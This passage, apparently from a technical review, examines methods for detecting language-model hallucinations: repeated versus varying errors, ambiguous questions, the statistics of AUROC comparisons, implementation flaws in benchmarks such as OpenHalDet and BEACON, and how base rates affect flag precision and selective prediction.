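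Results on TriviaQA were mixed. Using Qwen2.5 7B to score answers that Llama 3 8B had generated with the source passages available gave an AUROC of 0.772, while Llama's own perplexity gave 0.885. A second model may assign a low probability to a correct answer simply because it couldn't have answered the question itself.

Tan and colleagues train a second probe on the activations of another model as it processes the answer, and combine its score with that of the original probe. This raised the mean AUROC on repeated errors from 0.807 to 0.864 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset, and from 0.749 to 0.828 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped. However, when a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model processed answers from a 7-billion-parameter one, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's own probe.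 In such cases the gain may come mostly from the larger model's greater knowledge, and an application could use the larger model to generate the answer.

All these methods rely on models making different mistakes. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 GPQA questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Chance would produce about five matches, given how often each model picks each letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched on ten of the 14 questions they both got wrong, which is also more than chance would explain.

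These figures and Tan and colleagues' 9.6% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Ding counts only questions that both models got wrong, and each question has only three wrong options. Tan and colleagues count every question on which Qwen repeated an error, including those Llama answered correctly. Some of Ding's matches may also result from mistakes in the answer key. On one question, all the models chose D although the key gives B.

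### When right answers vary

Detectors based on disagreement are also less reliable on questions with several right answers. A model that gives four different correct answers a probability of 25% each has a semantic entropy of 1.39, the same as a model that guesses evenly among four wrong ones. Sequence probability has the same problem, since −log 0.25 is also 1.39. HumanEval is an extreme case, where the variety of correct programs made entropy a worse detector for larger models.

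The right answer to an ambiguous question depends on what the user meant. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) gives the example of asking for the lowest number on the FM dial without naming a country. A model that can answer correctly for every country may still give different numbers each time. It may also give the same country's number each time, which looks confident even if the user meant another country.

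Ambiguous questions are common in standard test sets. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a finding that more than half of natural search queries are ambiguous, and reports that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared these cases by writing 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The last leaves out a detail that the model would need to answer it. The researchers tested 16 scores on five models using the prediction-rejection ratio instead of AUROC. This measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are removed, with 0 for random removal and 1 for a perfect order.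 The averages included:

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Answer entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 scores did worse in both of the harder settings. Stated confidence ranked second when there was one right answer and last when there were several. Grouping answers by meaning barely helped in any setting, because it removes differences in wording but not differences between good answers.

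The drop for ambiguous questions depends partly on the grading. The judge accepted a response only if the model asked for clarification, which the models almost never did, so nearly all their answers counted as wrong, even when they fitted a reasonable reading. These answers looked more certain than ordinary wrong answers, so in this test they were much like repeated errors. A test that accepted any reasonable reading could give quite different results.

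*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains why entropy works for questions with one right answer. If entropy is high, no answer has a high probability, including the right one. Low entropy is less reliable because the model can be certain of a wrong answer, but this will be uncommon if the model is accurate overall.

With several right answers, this reasoning breaks down. Tomov and colleagues estimate how probable each right answer should be from how often Wikipedia mentions the fact. For a princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They then measure a model's error by how far its probabilities are from these:

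error = Σ P(answer in Wikipedia) × log [P(answer in Wikipedia) / P(answer from the model)]

A model that matches the Wikipedia figures has an entropy of 0.63 and an error of 0. One that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.06 but an error of 0.89. Judged by entropy alone, the second model would seem more reliable. Tomov and colleagues also prove that no score computed only from a model's answer probabilities can reliably separate the model's error from variety in the right answers.

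They tested this on 468 questions adapted from *MAQA* (2024), a benchmark of questions with several answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. They measured the chance that, of two questions, the one with the larger error gets the higher uncertainty score. For semantic entropy, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.52 to 0.59 on the MAQA questions and 0.57 to 0.67 on the AmbigQA ones. For an ensemble of three models, it also fell, from at least 0.85 on TriviaQA to about 0.5 on MAQA.

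These numbers resemble AUROCs, but they measure how well entropy tracks the gap between a model's answer frequencies and those in its sources. In the *Frozen* example, either model gives a right answer to someone who asks for one princess, yet Tomov and colleagues count the second as having a large error. It's also unclear why a good model should name Elsa twice as often as Anna just because Wikipedia does. Their results show that entropy is a poor measure of this gap. Goloburda and colleagues' results are better evidence about detecting wrong answers, and they show a substantial but smaller loss.

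Some right answers vary because they are lucky guesses. Althoubi works out how much this limits detectors on multiple-choice tests, assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of GPQA questions right, and random guessing would get 25%. It must then have known (0.386 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 18% of the answers, so about 47% of its right answers were known and 53% were lucky. A perfect score for uncertainty would rank the known answers correctly but could do no better than chance on the lucky ones:

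highest possible AUROC = 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.5 = 0.735

The measured AUROC of agreement was 0.605, which looks less poor next to a limit of 0.735 than next to 1.

### Should users care why an answer is wrong?

A wrong answer can do the same harm whether or not the model would repeat it, so a developer choosing a detector should want AUROC calculated over all errors. A method that finds every confabulation is of limited use if most of an application's errors are learned misconceptions. But the overall AUROC is a good guide only if the test has roughly the same mix of errors as the application. In Tan and colleagues' results, raising the share of repeated errors from 20% to 50% put P(True) ahead of semantic entropy.

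The overall figure also doesn't show which errors the detector misses. Suppose an application gives 300 wrong answers, of which 210 vary and 90 repeat. If a detector flags 90% of the errors that vary and 10% of those that repeat, it misses 21 varying errors and 81 repeated ones. Nearly 80% of the missed errors are repeated, and drawing more samples from the same model will do little to find them. The developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as a second model or a reliable source.

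Reporting AUROC separately for each kind of error would show this. *The DECK Taxonomy* divides hallucinations more finely into four kinds, by whether sampled answers agree and whether token probabilities are high, and argues that each kind calls for a different combination of detectors. Researchers who divide errors by agreement should use different samples for the division and for the detector's score. Otherwise, the same chance agreement among samples will put an error in the "repeated" group and lower its score, which exaggerates the difference between the groups.

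## How rankings change across datasets, models and implementations

Semantic entropy ranked first in the Oxford group's 2024 comparison, with an average AUROC of 0.79. In OpenHalDet, a benchmark Li and colleagues published in June 2026, it ranked between 13th and 16th out of 17, depending on the model. Differences in models, tasks or code could explain a reversal like this. Chance also plays a part, and its effect is the easiest to calculate.

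### How far chance can move an AUROC

Another set of questions of the same kind would give a slightly different AUROC. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of this variation. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper gives a formula for it, where A is the AUROC, W the number of wrong answers and R the number of right ones:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (W − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (R − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (W × R)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

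Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ approximates the chance that two random wrong answers both outscore a random right answer, and Q₂ the chance that one random wrong answer outscores two random right ones. The formula includes them because pairs share answers, so one oddly scored answer affects every pair it belongs to.

With an AUROC of 0.75 and 200 answers of each kind, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625. Then

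SE² = (0.1875 + 199 × 0.0375 + 199 × 0.0804) / 40,000 = 0.00059

and the standard error is 0.024. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 0.70 to 0.80.

If only 20 of the 400 answers are wrong, the standard error rises to 0.064 and the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.88. The standard error therefore depends more on the size of the smaller group than on the total number of answers. Testing an accurate model takes many questions, since a model that errs on 4% of them has to answer 5,000 to produce 200 wrong answers.

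### Comparing two detectors on the same answers

Suppose two detectors have AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80, each with a standard error of 0.024. If they had scored separate sets of answers, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.024² + 0.024²) = 0.034. The gap of 0.05 would be only 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

Most studies run both detectors on the same answers, though. A test set that happens to contain many obvious errors will then raise both AUROCs, and this shared variation cancels out of the difference:

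SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two AUROCs across repeated test sets. If r is 0.6, the standard error falls to 0.021 and the same gap is 2.3 standard errors, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

A paired bootstrap estimates this without a formula. The software draws 400 answers at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, calculates both AUROCs on that draw and records the difference. It does this a thousand times or so. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation. Both detectors have to use the same draw each time, or the shared variation doesn't cancel. (DeLong's test does a similar job with a formula.)

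Two detectors' confidence intervals can overlap even when one reliably outperforms the other. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, Li and colleagues report 95% AUROC intervals of 0.846 to 0.876 for a probe called MIND and 0.829 to 0.863 for SelfCheckGPT. These intervals overlap, but Li and colleagues note that they are not pairwise tests, and a paired test on the same 1,964 answers might still find a reliable difference. The intervals also leave out variation from new sampled answers, new labels or retraining, so the full uncertainty is larger.

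### What OpenHalDet found

OpenHalDet has 17 datasets. Eight are for question answering, and the others cover maths, science, Python code, summaries, answers from retrieved documents, tool calls and multilingual reading. The four main models are Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Every detector scores the same answers and is evaluated against the same labels from GPT-4o mini. Methods that compare samples use the same five samples, drawn at temperature 1.

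Many of the 16 detectors had never been tested on the same data. SelfCheckGPT, for instance, had been tested on biographies written by GPT-3, and a probe called SAPLMA on true and false statements about cities, animals and companies.

These are the average AUROCs over the eight question-answering datasets:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
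| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| MIND (probe) | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.754 | 0.783 |
| PRISM (probe) | 0.820 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.710 |
| SEP (probe) | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |

Perplexity beat self-evaluation (the bare form of P(True)) on both Llama models and lost to it on both Qwen models. This reversal is unlikely to be chance, because perplexity was ahead on seven of the eight datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, and self-evaluation was ahead on seven of the eight with Qwen3 8B. A researcher who tested only one of these models could therefore reach a conclusion about the two methods that the other model would contradict.

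A trained probe came first on every model, but PRISM led on Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA on Qwen3 8B and MIND on the other two. SEP nearly matched the leader on the larger Llama model but scored below perplexity on the smaller one. Another trained probe, ICR Probe, averaged only 0.58 to 0.61 on question answering, so access to activations did not by itself ensure a high score.

The order also changes from task to task. With Llama 3.2 3B, the AUROCs were:

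| Task | Perplexity | Self-evaluation | Semantic entropy | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.660 | 0.784 |
| Python code | 0.544 | 0.774 | 0.577 | 0.655 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.791 | 0.522 | 0.764 | 0.751 |
| Tool calls | 0.658 | 0.596 | 0.632 | 0.880 |
| Summaries | 0.579 | 0.593 | 0.561 | 0.594 |

Self-evaluation is the best of the four detectors on code but close to chance on multilingual reading, where semantic entropy slightly outscores the probe. None of the four is much use on summaries.

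The contrast between the model families also depends on the task. When models answered from retrieved documents, self-evaluation scored higher than perplexity on Llama 3.1 8B (0.730 against 0.708) and lower on Qwen3 8B (0.567 against 0.690). On question answering, the order was reversed for both models.

The methods also differ in running time. Li and colleagues tested them on up to 100 examples with Llama 3.2 3B on one GPU. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds, self-evaluation took 174 seconds, and semantic entropy took 444 seconds, nearly all of it for the extra samples.

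### Small test sets inside a large benchmark

A benchmark with 17 datasets can still have very few test answers for some of them. HumanEval has only 33 for Llama 3.2 3B, and the 95% interval for perplexity's AUROC on those answers is 0.30 to 0.77.

Some other test sets appear to have been even smaller. All 17 AUROCs for Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA are multiples of 1/128. A test with eight wrong answers and eight right ones, for example, would produce this pattern, because it has 64 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, and a tie counts as half a pair. Self-evaluation scored 0.969 on this dataset and perplexity 0.531. Without HotpotQA, self-evaluation's lead over perplexity on Qwen3 8B shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05, so about half of the lead came from what looks like a handful of answers.

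Similarly, nearly all the scores for Qwen3 14B on SVAMP fit a test with five wrong answers and 135 right ones. On such a test, self-evaluation's AUROC of 0.9985 means it misordered one of the 675 pairs of right and wrong answers. This result is fragile because it depends on only five wrong answers.

Li and colleagues' measurements of cost provide an accidental experiment on sample size. They used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, of which a fifth were for testing. The table compares the resulting AUROCs for Llama 3.2 3B with averages from the main results for the same four datasets:

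| Detector | Main results | Cost measurements |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.725 | 0.583 |
| MIND | 0.725 | 0.629 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.701 | 0.815 |
| SAR | 0.704 | 0.848 |

(SAR weights sampled answers by how similar they are in meaning.)

The probes lead in the main results, but the other two methods score far higher in the smaller run. The probes probably did worse there because they had only about 60 training answers per dataset, while the other two methods need no training. Chance must explain some of the remaining gap, since each test set had about 20 answers.

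### Scores that never fall below 0.5

OpenHalDet reports more than 1,100 AUROCs for the four main models, and none is below 0.5. Many of these results are weak. For example, length-normalised entropy scored 0.509 on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.2 3B, with an interval from 0.418 to 0.596. With so many weak results, some should have fallen below 0.5 by chance, so it would be very surprising that none did if Li and colleagues had fixed each score's direction beforehand.

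This probably happened because of a step described in an appendix. Before resampling, Li and colleagues fixed the direction of each score on the full test set, using the same rule as in their main evaluation. They therefore seem to have used the test labels to reverse any score whose AUROC was below 0.5.

Reversing results below 0.5 raises AUROC most for weak detectors and small test sets. If a useless detector's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of s, reversing the low results raises its average to about 0.5 + 0.8s. That is 0.54 on TruthfulQA, which has 154 answers, and about 0.60 on HumanEval. Users of a detector in an application have no test labels for choosing the direction, so some detectors that score between 0.5 and 0.6 may rank answers in the wrong direction in use.

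The rule hardly affects high scores, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 almost certainly had the right direction already. Semantic entropy's averages are low enough that the rule could have raised them, so the rule does not explain its poor ranking.

For Qwen3 8B, length-normalised entropy has exactly the same AUROC as perplexity on 13 of the 17 datasets. When the samples' token probabilities are missing, Li and colleagues' code uses the single answer's instead, which would turn length-normalised entropy into perplexity. HaloScope, another detector that reads activations, has identical scores for the two smaller Llama models on nine datasets. Two models that write different answers would not get the same scores this often by coincidence, so the HaloScope results probably contain a copying error.

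### Why semantic entropy does worse here

The reversal is partly due to the choice of baselines. The 2024 study did not include perplexity, so it did not show that semantic entropy beats perplexity. But in OpenHalDet, semantic entropy also scores below length-normalised entropy on question answering with all four models, whereas it scored above the entropy baselines in both the 2023 and 2024 studies.

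The tasks are different too. Two of the eight question-answering sets are multiple choice, several supply a passage that contains the answer, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which a model may repeat every time. The Oxford group had removed the passages and concentrated on open questions. TriviaQA is the closest match between the two studies, and these were the AUROCs on it:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
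|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.910 | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.780 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.709 | 0.791 | 0.715 | 0.714 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.920 | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.826 |

Semantic entropy still comes last, so the mix of tasks cannot be the whole explanation.

Li and colleagues' version also differs from the original in using RoBERTa as the entailment model, because the usual DeBERTa model would not run in their software, and in drawing five samples instead of ten. Neither change looks decisive, because SelfCheckGPT did very well with the same five samples and the same RoBERTa model. Ciosek and colleagues also got an average of 0.765 for semantic entropy with five samples. But SelfCheckGPT has two advantages. It checks the samples against the labelled answer, and its score is continuous, whereas semantic entropy computed by counting five samples can take only seven values, which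 produces many ties.

How the code weights the samples may matter more. It turns each sample's log-probability into a weight, and the description suggests that the log-probability is summed over the whole answer without adjusting for length. Suppose five long answers all mean different things and have log-probabilities of −20, −25, −30, −35 and −40. The first gets a weight of 0.993, and the semantic entropy is 0.04, close to the 0 that five answers with the same meaning would get. Counting the answers equally would give 1.61, the maximum for five answers.

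This would matter most where answers are long, and the results on the maths problems in GSM8K are consistent with that. Semantic entropy scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on all four models, while lexical similarity, which measures how many words the same five samples share, scored between 0.66 and 0.72. The samples therefore contained useful evidence that this version of semantic entropy failed to capture.

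Villani and colleagues compared two versions of semantic entropy, using ten samples for each. The version that counts samples beat the one that weights them by probability on all eight datasets with GPT-4o mini and on seven of eight with Llama 3 8B. Ciosek and colleagues had earlier found almost no difference between the versions when using length-normalised probabilities.

Multiple-choice questions are also difficult because a model may answer with just a letter, and an entailment model has little to compare in "B" and "C". Li and colleagues describe replacing the letter with the text of the option for SelfCheckGPT, but they mention no such step for semantic entropy. On ARC-Challenge science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.721 and semantic entropy scored 0.550.

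OpenHalDet is good evidence that one implementation of semantic entropy works poorly on a wide range of tasks, but much weaker evidence about the method as the Oxford group ran it. Nobody has yet rerun the benchmark with equal weights, ten samples and the original entailment model. Doing so would take fairly little compute and would show whether the original method also performs poorly.

### BEACON's baseline

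Researchers who propose a detector usually have to run the older ones themselves and have little reason to spend time improving them. In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.812 for their method and 0.595 for semantic entropy. BEACON runs each question through the model about 30 times and computes 31 features from the results. It combines the features using a classifier made of many small decision trees, trained on labelled answers.

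The main problem with the comparison is that it pools seven datasets whose error rates range from 27% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ to 85% on MuSiQue, where each question needs facts from several documents. A score based only on the error rate of each answer's dataset couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one within any dataset. But on the numbers of answers that Bera and colleagues list, it would have an AUROC of about 0.78 across the pooled data.

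BEACON trains on answers from all seven datasets, so it could learn which datasets are hard and use that as a shortcut. Bera and colleagues rescale the features within each dataset, which removes differences in the features' averages between datasets, but a classifier may still recognise yes-or-no questions by how the features vary. Raw semantic entropy isn't trained, so it can't learn this shortcut.

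When Bera and colleagues trained and tested BEACON on one dataset at a time, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 on BoolQ to 0.75 on TruthfulQA and averaged 0.63. Training on less data may explain part of the drop. They don't report semantic entropy's AUROC for each dataset, so we can't tell how much of the 0.22 gap between the two methods would remain.

Another baseline's score suggests an error. "Cluster entropy" should measure nearly the same thing as semantic entropy, but its AUROC is 0.281. Reversed, it would score 0.719 and be by far the best of the single-feature baselines. Two such similar measures should not predict hallucination in opposite directions, and a developer would normally check the code before publishing either AUROC.

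The BEACON abstract also reports a generous figure for the improvement over semantic entropy. Its 0.2298 comes from the best single run, which used a different kind of classifier, while BEACON's average of 0.812 is an improvement of 0.217. The listed datasets add up to 6,017 answers, not the stated 7,617. The paper labels answers by embedding similarity with a threshold of 0.85, which can mark correct answers as wrong because they are wordy.

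Combining several kinds of evidence may well help, as other studies have found. But 0.595 is a poor estimate of how well semantic entropy can perform, and later papers should not repeat it as the established score.

### One codebase, ten models

Villani and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with ten models and eight datasets. Their own single-answer score had a median AUROC of 0.653 over the 80 combinations, compared with 0.652 for perplexity.

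They used the same 500 answers to build the reference distribution behind their score and to test the score, which can inflate its AUROC. The effect was probably small here, because a version that used no labels had the same median. They also compared 44 formulas for combining entropy statistics on the same 80 combinations and found that the one they chose ranked best. This gives their formula a slight advantage, which matters because the lead is only 0.001.

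The share of wrong answers ranged from 4% to 78%. At 4%, a set of 500 answers contains only about 20 wrong ones, so an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of 0.064. Many of the rankings for individual datasets are therefore uncertain.

The study's most useful result for comparing older methods is in its appendix, since the main table leaves out P(True). Averaging the eight datasets for four of the models gives:

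| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

P(True) is close to useless on the two Llama models but the best of the three on the two OpenAI models. With GPT-4o mini, it ranked first among all methods on six of the eight datasets. The same team wrote the code for every row, so differences in implementation are a less likely explanation than they would be between papers. Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation improves with model size, which also suggests that the models really do differ.

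Parts of the procedure changed along with the model. Villani and colleagues graded greedy answers from the open models and answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from OpenAI's models. According to the appendix, GPT-4.1 nano labelled the open models' answers and the newer GPT-5.4 labelled those from OpenAI's models. Better labels alone could raise every AUROC for OpenAI's models, but they would not explain why the AUROC of semantic entropy fell.

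### LM-Polygraph as a common library

Shared code is one remedy for uneven baselines. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) introduced an open-source library with many uncertainty scores behind one interface, so researchers can add a new method and run it alongside the old ones. The first experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues later turned the library into a full benchmark in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024).

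LM-Polygraph provides an independent check, but its numbers are not AUROCs. It uses the prediction-rejection ratio. Plotting the average quality of the remaining answers against the share removed gives a curve, and the ratio compares areas under three such curves:

ratio = (area for the detector − area for random removal) / (area for perfect removal − area for random removal)

Answer quality can be graded instead of labeled right or wrong, so no threshold is needed. However, the ratio can rank detectors differently from AUROC. Detectors B and C from the earlier example, each with four right and three wrong answers, both have an AUROC of 0.75. Removing one answer at a time gives B a ratio of 0.47 and C 0.70. B's ratio is lower because one of its wrong answers has the second-lowest score and so stays in the average almost to the end.

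In results from the library, semantic entropy looks competitive but not dominant. Goloburda and colleagues ran all their methods through it, and on questions with one right answer, semantic entropy scored almost the same as answer entropy and sequence probability.

A common library doesn't remove every source of disagreement. The labels can still be biased towards some scores, as Santilli and colleagues suspect they were in LM-Polygraph's benchmark. Any bug in the library also affects everyone who uses it, although having more users makes the bug more likely to be found.

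### Trained detectors on unfamiliar data

The probes that lead OpenHalDet had an advantage over perplexity and semantic entropy because they were trained on labelled answers to the same kinds of question they were tested on. Li and colleagues put 60% of each dataset into a training split. GPT-4o mini labelled both the training and test answers, so a probe could also raise its score by learning the labeller's mistakes.

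Two of the probes, SEP and MIND, differ from their original versions. The inventors of SEP (semantic entropy probe) trained it to predict semantic entropy from activations, and MIND originally needed no correctness labels. Li and colleagues trained both on correctness labels so that they would work across all the tasks. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but the resulting scores are little evidence of how well the label-free versions work.

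A developer with a few thousand labelled answers from an application could expect results similar to OpenHalDet's. A developer without them would depend on how well a probe transfers from other data. In Tan and colleagues' tests, moving a probe between TriviaQA and SciQ lowered its average AUROC by only 0.02 on errors that vary and 0.06 on errors that repeat. Both datasets contain short factual questions, which made transfer easier. The performance of Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) predictor dropped far more when it was trained only on trivia and tested on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply a missing word.

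Transfer between models is harder still for a probe, because another model's activations don't have the same meaning. Detectors that use only text avoid this problem, but they can also transfer poorly. BEACON's full title includes the term "cross-model", but all its results come from one model, Mistral 7B. Bera and colleagues also looked at Llama 3.1 8B and found that the averages of seven of the 31 features differed more than threefold between the models. They expect rescaling the features with 50 to 100 unlabelled examples to fix most of this, but they have not tested it.

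### How old the tested models are

The newest models in the tests by OpenHalDet, BEACON and Villani and colleagues, which used the models' answers, are the Qwen3 family and GPT-4.1. They date from spring 2025, about a year and a half before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest models of late 2026. Most of the other models tested are older and have between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The largest is Llama 3.3 70B, which Li and colleagues ran on seven datasets. Averaged over these datasets, MIND scored 0.796, self-evaluation 0.740, perplexity 0.718 and semantic entropy 0.620. The order was much the same on the Qwen models.

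There is little evidence about recent models. Braun and colleagues tested three open reasoning models from the latest generation, and Meyer and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. P(True) did far better in Meyer and colleagues' test than it had on most older models. This fits the pattern in Villani and colleagues' results, but Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash each made fewer than ten mistakes.

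These comparisons are hard to extend to the strongest models. Outside researchers can't run probes on commercial models whose activations are private, and some providers don't release token probabilities either, which rules out perplexity. The usual question sets are also becoming too easy. A model that gets nearly all of TriviaQA right leaves few errors to detect, and a growing share of the apparent errors will come from faulty reference answers. A useful test would need enough harder questions, with carefully checked answers, to produce a few hundred real mistakes.

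## From a ranking to a decision about each answer

Once a developer has picked a threshold, only the detector's mistakes at that threshold matter. AUROC doesn't give the number of mistakes at any one threshold. It also leaves out the base rate of hallucinations, which largely determines what share of the detector's warnings are correct.

### One threshold, two base rates

Suppose a detector flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones at its chosen threshold. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.78, close to the Oxford group's average of 0.79 for semantic entropy. For 1,000 answers, the results at two base rates are:

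| | 40% of answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 240 of 400 | 30 of 50 |
| Right answers flagged | 120 of 600 | 190 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 240 of 360 (67%) | 30 of 220 (14%) |
| Errors among unflagged answers | 160 of 640 (25%) | 20 of 780 (2.6%) |

Two in three flags are correct at the higher base rate, but only about one in seven at the lower one. People who see about six false flags for every correct one will probably start to ignore the flags.

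The general rule is

correct flags / false flags = (wrong answers / right answers) × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

In the example, the true-positive rate is three times the false-positive rate. For two flags in three to be correct when only 5% of answers are wrong, the true-positive rate would have to be 38 times the false-positive rate. A detector could reach that ratio by flagging 38% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones. Flags therefore become less reliable as models become more accurate, unless detectors improve too.

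Villani and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a statistical hypothesis test, as does *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*. Such a test can limit the false-positive rate. For a limit of 10%, the developer collects scores for known right answers and sets the threshold so that only 10% of those scores exceed it. This limits how many right answers the application blocks, but most flags could still be false. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the detector would flag 95 of the 950 right answers. Even if it also caught all 50 errors, about two flags in three would be false.

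### Precision–recall and rejection curves

In the table, precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 67% in the first column and 14% in the second, while recall (the true-positive rate) is 60% in both. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision over all levels of recall so, unlike AUROC, it measures how far someone can trust the flags.

Farquhar and colleagues use a different measure, rejection accuracy, which is the share of correct answers among those left after discarding the ones with the highest scores. In the example, discarding the flagged answers raises accuracy from 60% to 75% at the higher base rate, and from 95% to 97.4% at the lower one. The area under the rejection-accuracy curve (AURAC) averages this accuracy over every possible share of answers kept. It measures how accurate an application would be if it declined the questions with the highest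 scores.

These two measures can favour different detectors. Take detectors B (wrong, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right) and C (right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right, right) from the earlier example:

| | AUROC | AUPRC | AURAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector B | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Detector C | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

(AUPRC here is the average of the precision at each wrong answer.)

B has the higher AUPRC because the first two answers it flags are both wrong. C has the higher AURAC because the three answers it scores lowest are all correct. An editor with time to check two answers should use B, while an application that shows only its three safest answers should use C.

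AURAC also depends heavily on the model's accuracy, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. A useless detector has an AURAC equal to the accuracy, so it scores 0.90 on a model that is right 90% of the time. A perfect detector on a model that is right half the time scores only 0.85. Comparing AURACs therefore makes sense only for detectors that score the same answers. (The prediction-rejection ratio rescales the area to reduce this problem.)

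Like AUROC, both areas are averages, so they can hide where along the curve one detector overtakes another. On the claims from GPT-4's biographies, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than P(True). Its rejection accuracy was also higher until Farquhar and colleagues had discarded a fifth of the claims, after which P(True) had the higher accuracy. An application that can withhold a third of its claims might therefore do better with P(True), although the difference was small and the test had only 150 claims.

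AUPRC changes with the base rate. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, a study from March 2026, gives a clear example with semantic entropy on Llama 3.2 3B:

| | TriviaQA | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers wrong | 35.8% | 78.0% |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.688 |
| AUPRC | 0.767 | 0.866 |
| AUPRC of random scores | 0.358 | 0.780 |

Semantic entropy was much worse at ranking the medical answers, yet its AUPRC rose because most of those answers were wrong, so even random flags would usually have been correct. Its lead over random scores fell from 0.41 to 0.09.

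### Aiming for a target error rate

The same study tests selective prediction, in which a system answers only if its risk score is below a threshold. A developer might want an error rate of at most 10% among the answers the system gives. The researchers choose the highest threshold that meets such a target on one set of labelled answers, then measure the error rate on another set.

The experiments used TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, which consists of medical exam questions converted from multiple choice to open answers. The models were Ministral 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. Each model answered 1,000 questions per dataset, of which 700 were for training, 150 for setting thresholds and 150 for testing. Semantic entropy was calculated from counts over ten samples, and an LLM judge labelled the answers.

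The proposed improvement is to add a correctness probe, which reads the activations at the end of the question and estimates whether the coming answer will be right. A second classifier then combines the probe's estimate with an entropy score. The "target gap" in the table is the average difference between the target error rate and the actual one, for targets from 5% to 30%. These are averages over the four models:

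| Score | AUROC: TriviaQA | AUROC: BioASQ | AUROC: MedicalQA | Target gap: TriviaQA | Target gap: BioASQ | Target gap: MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token loss | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.189 | 0.278 | 0.553 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.411 |
| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.061 | 0.215 | 0.491 |
| Semantic entropy and probe | 0.839 | 0.744 | 0.691 | 0.053 | 0.156 | 0.494 |

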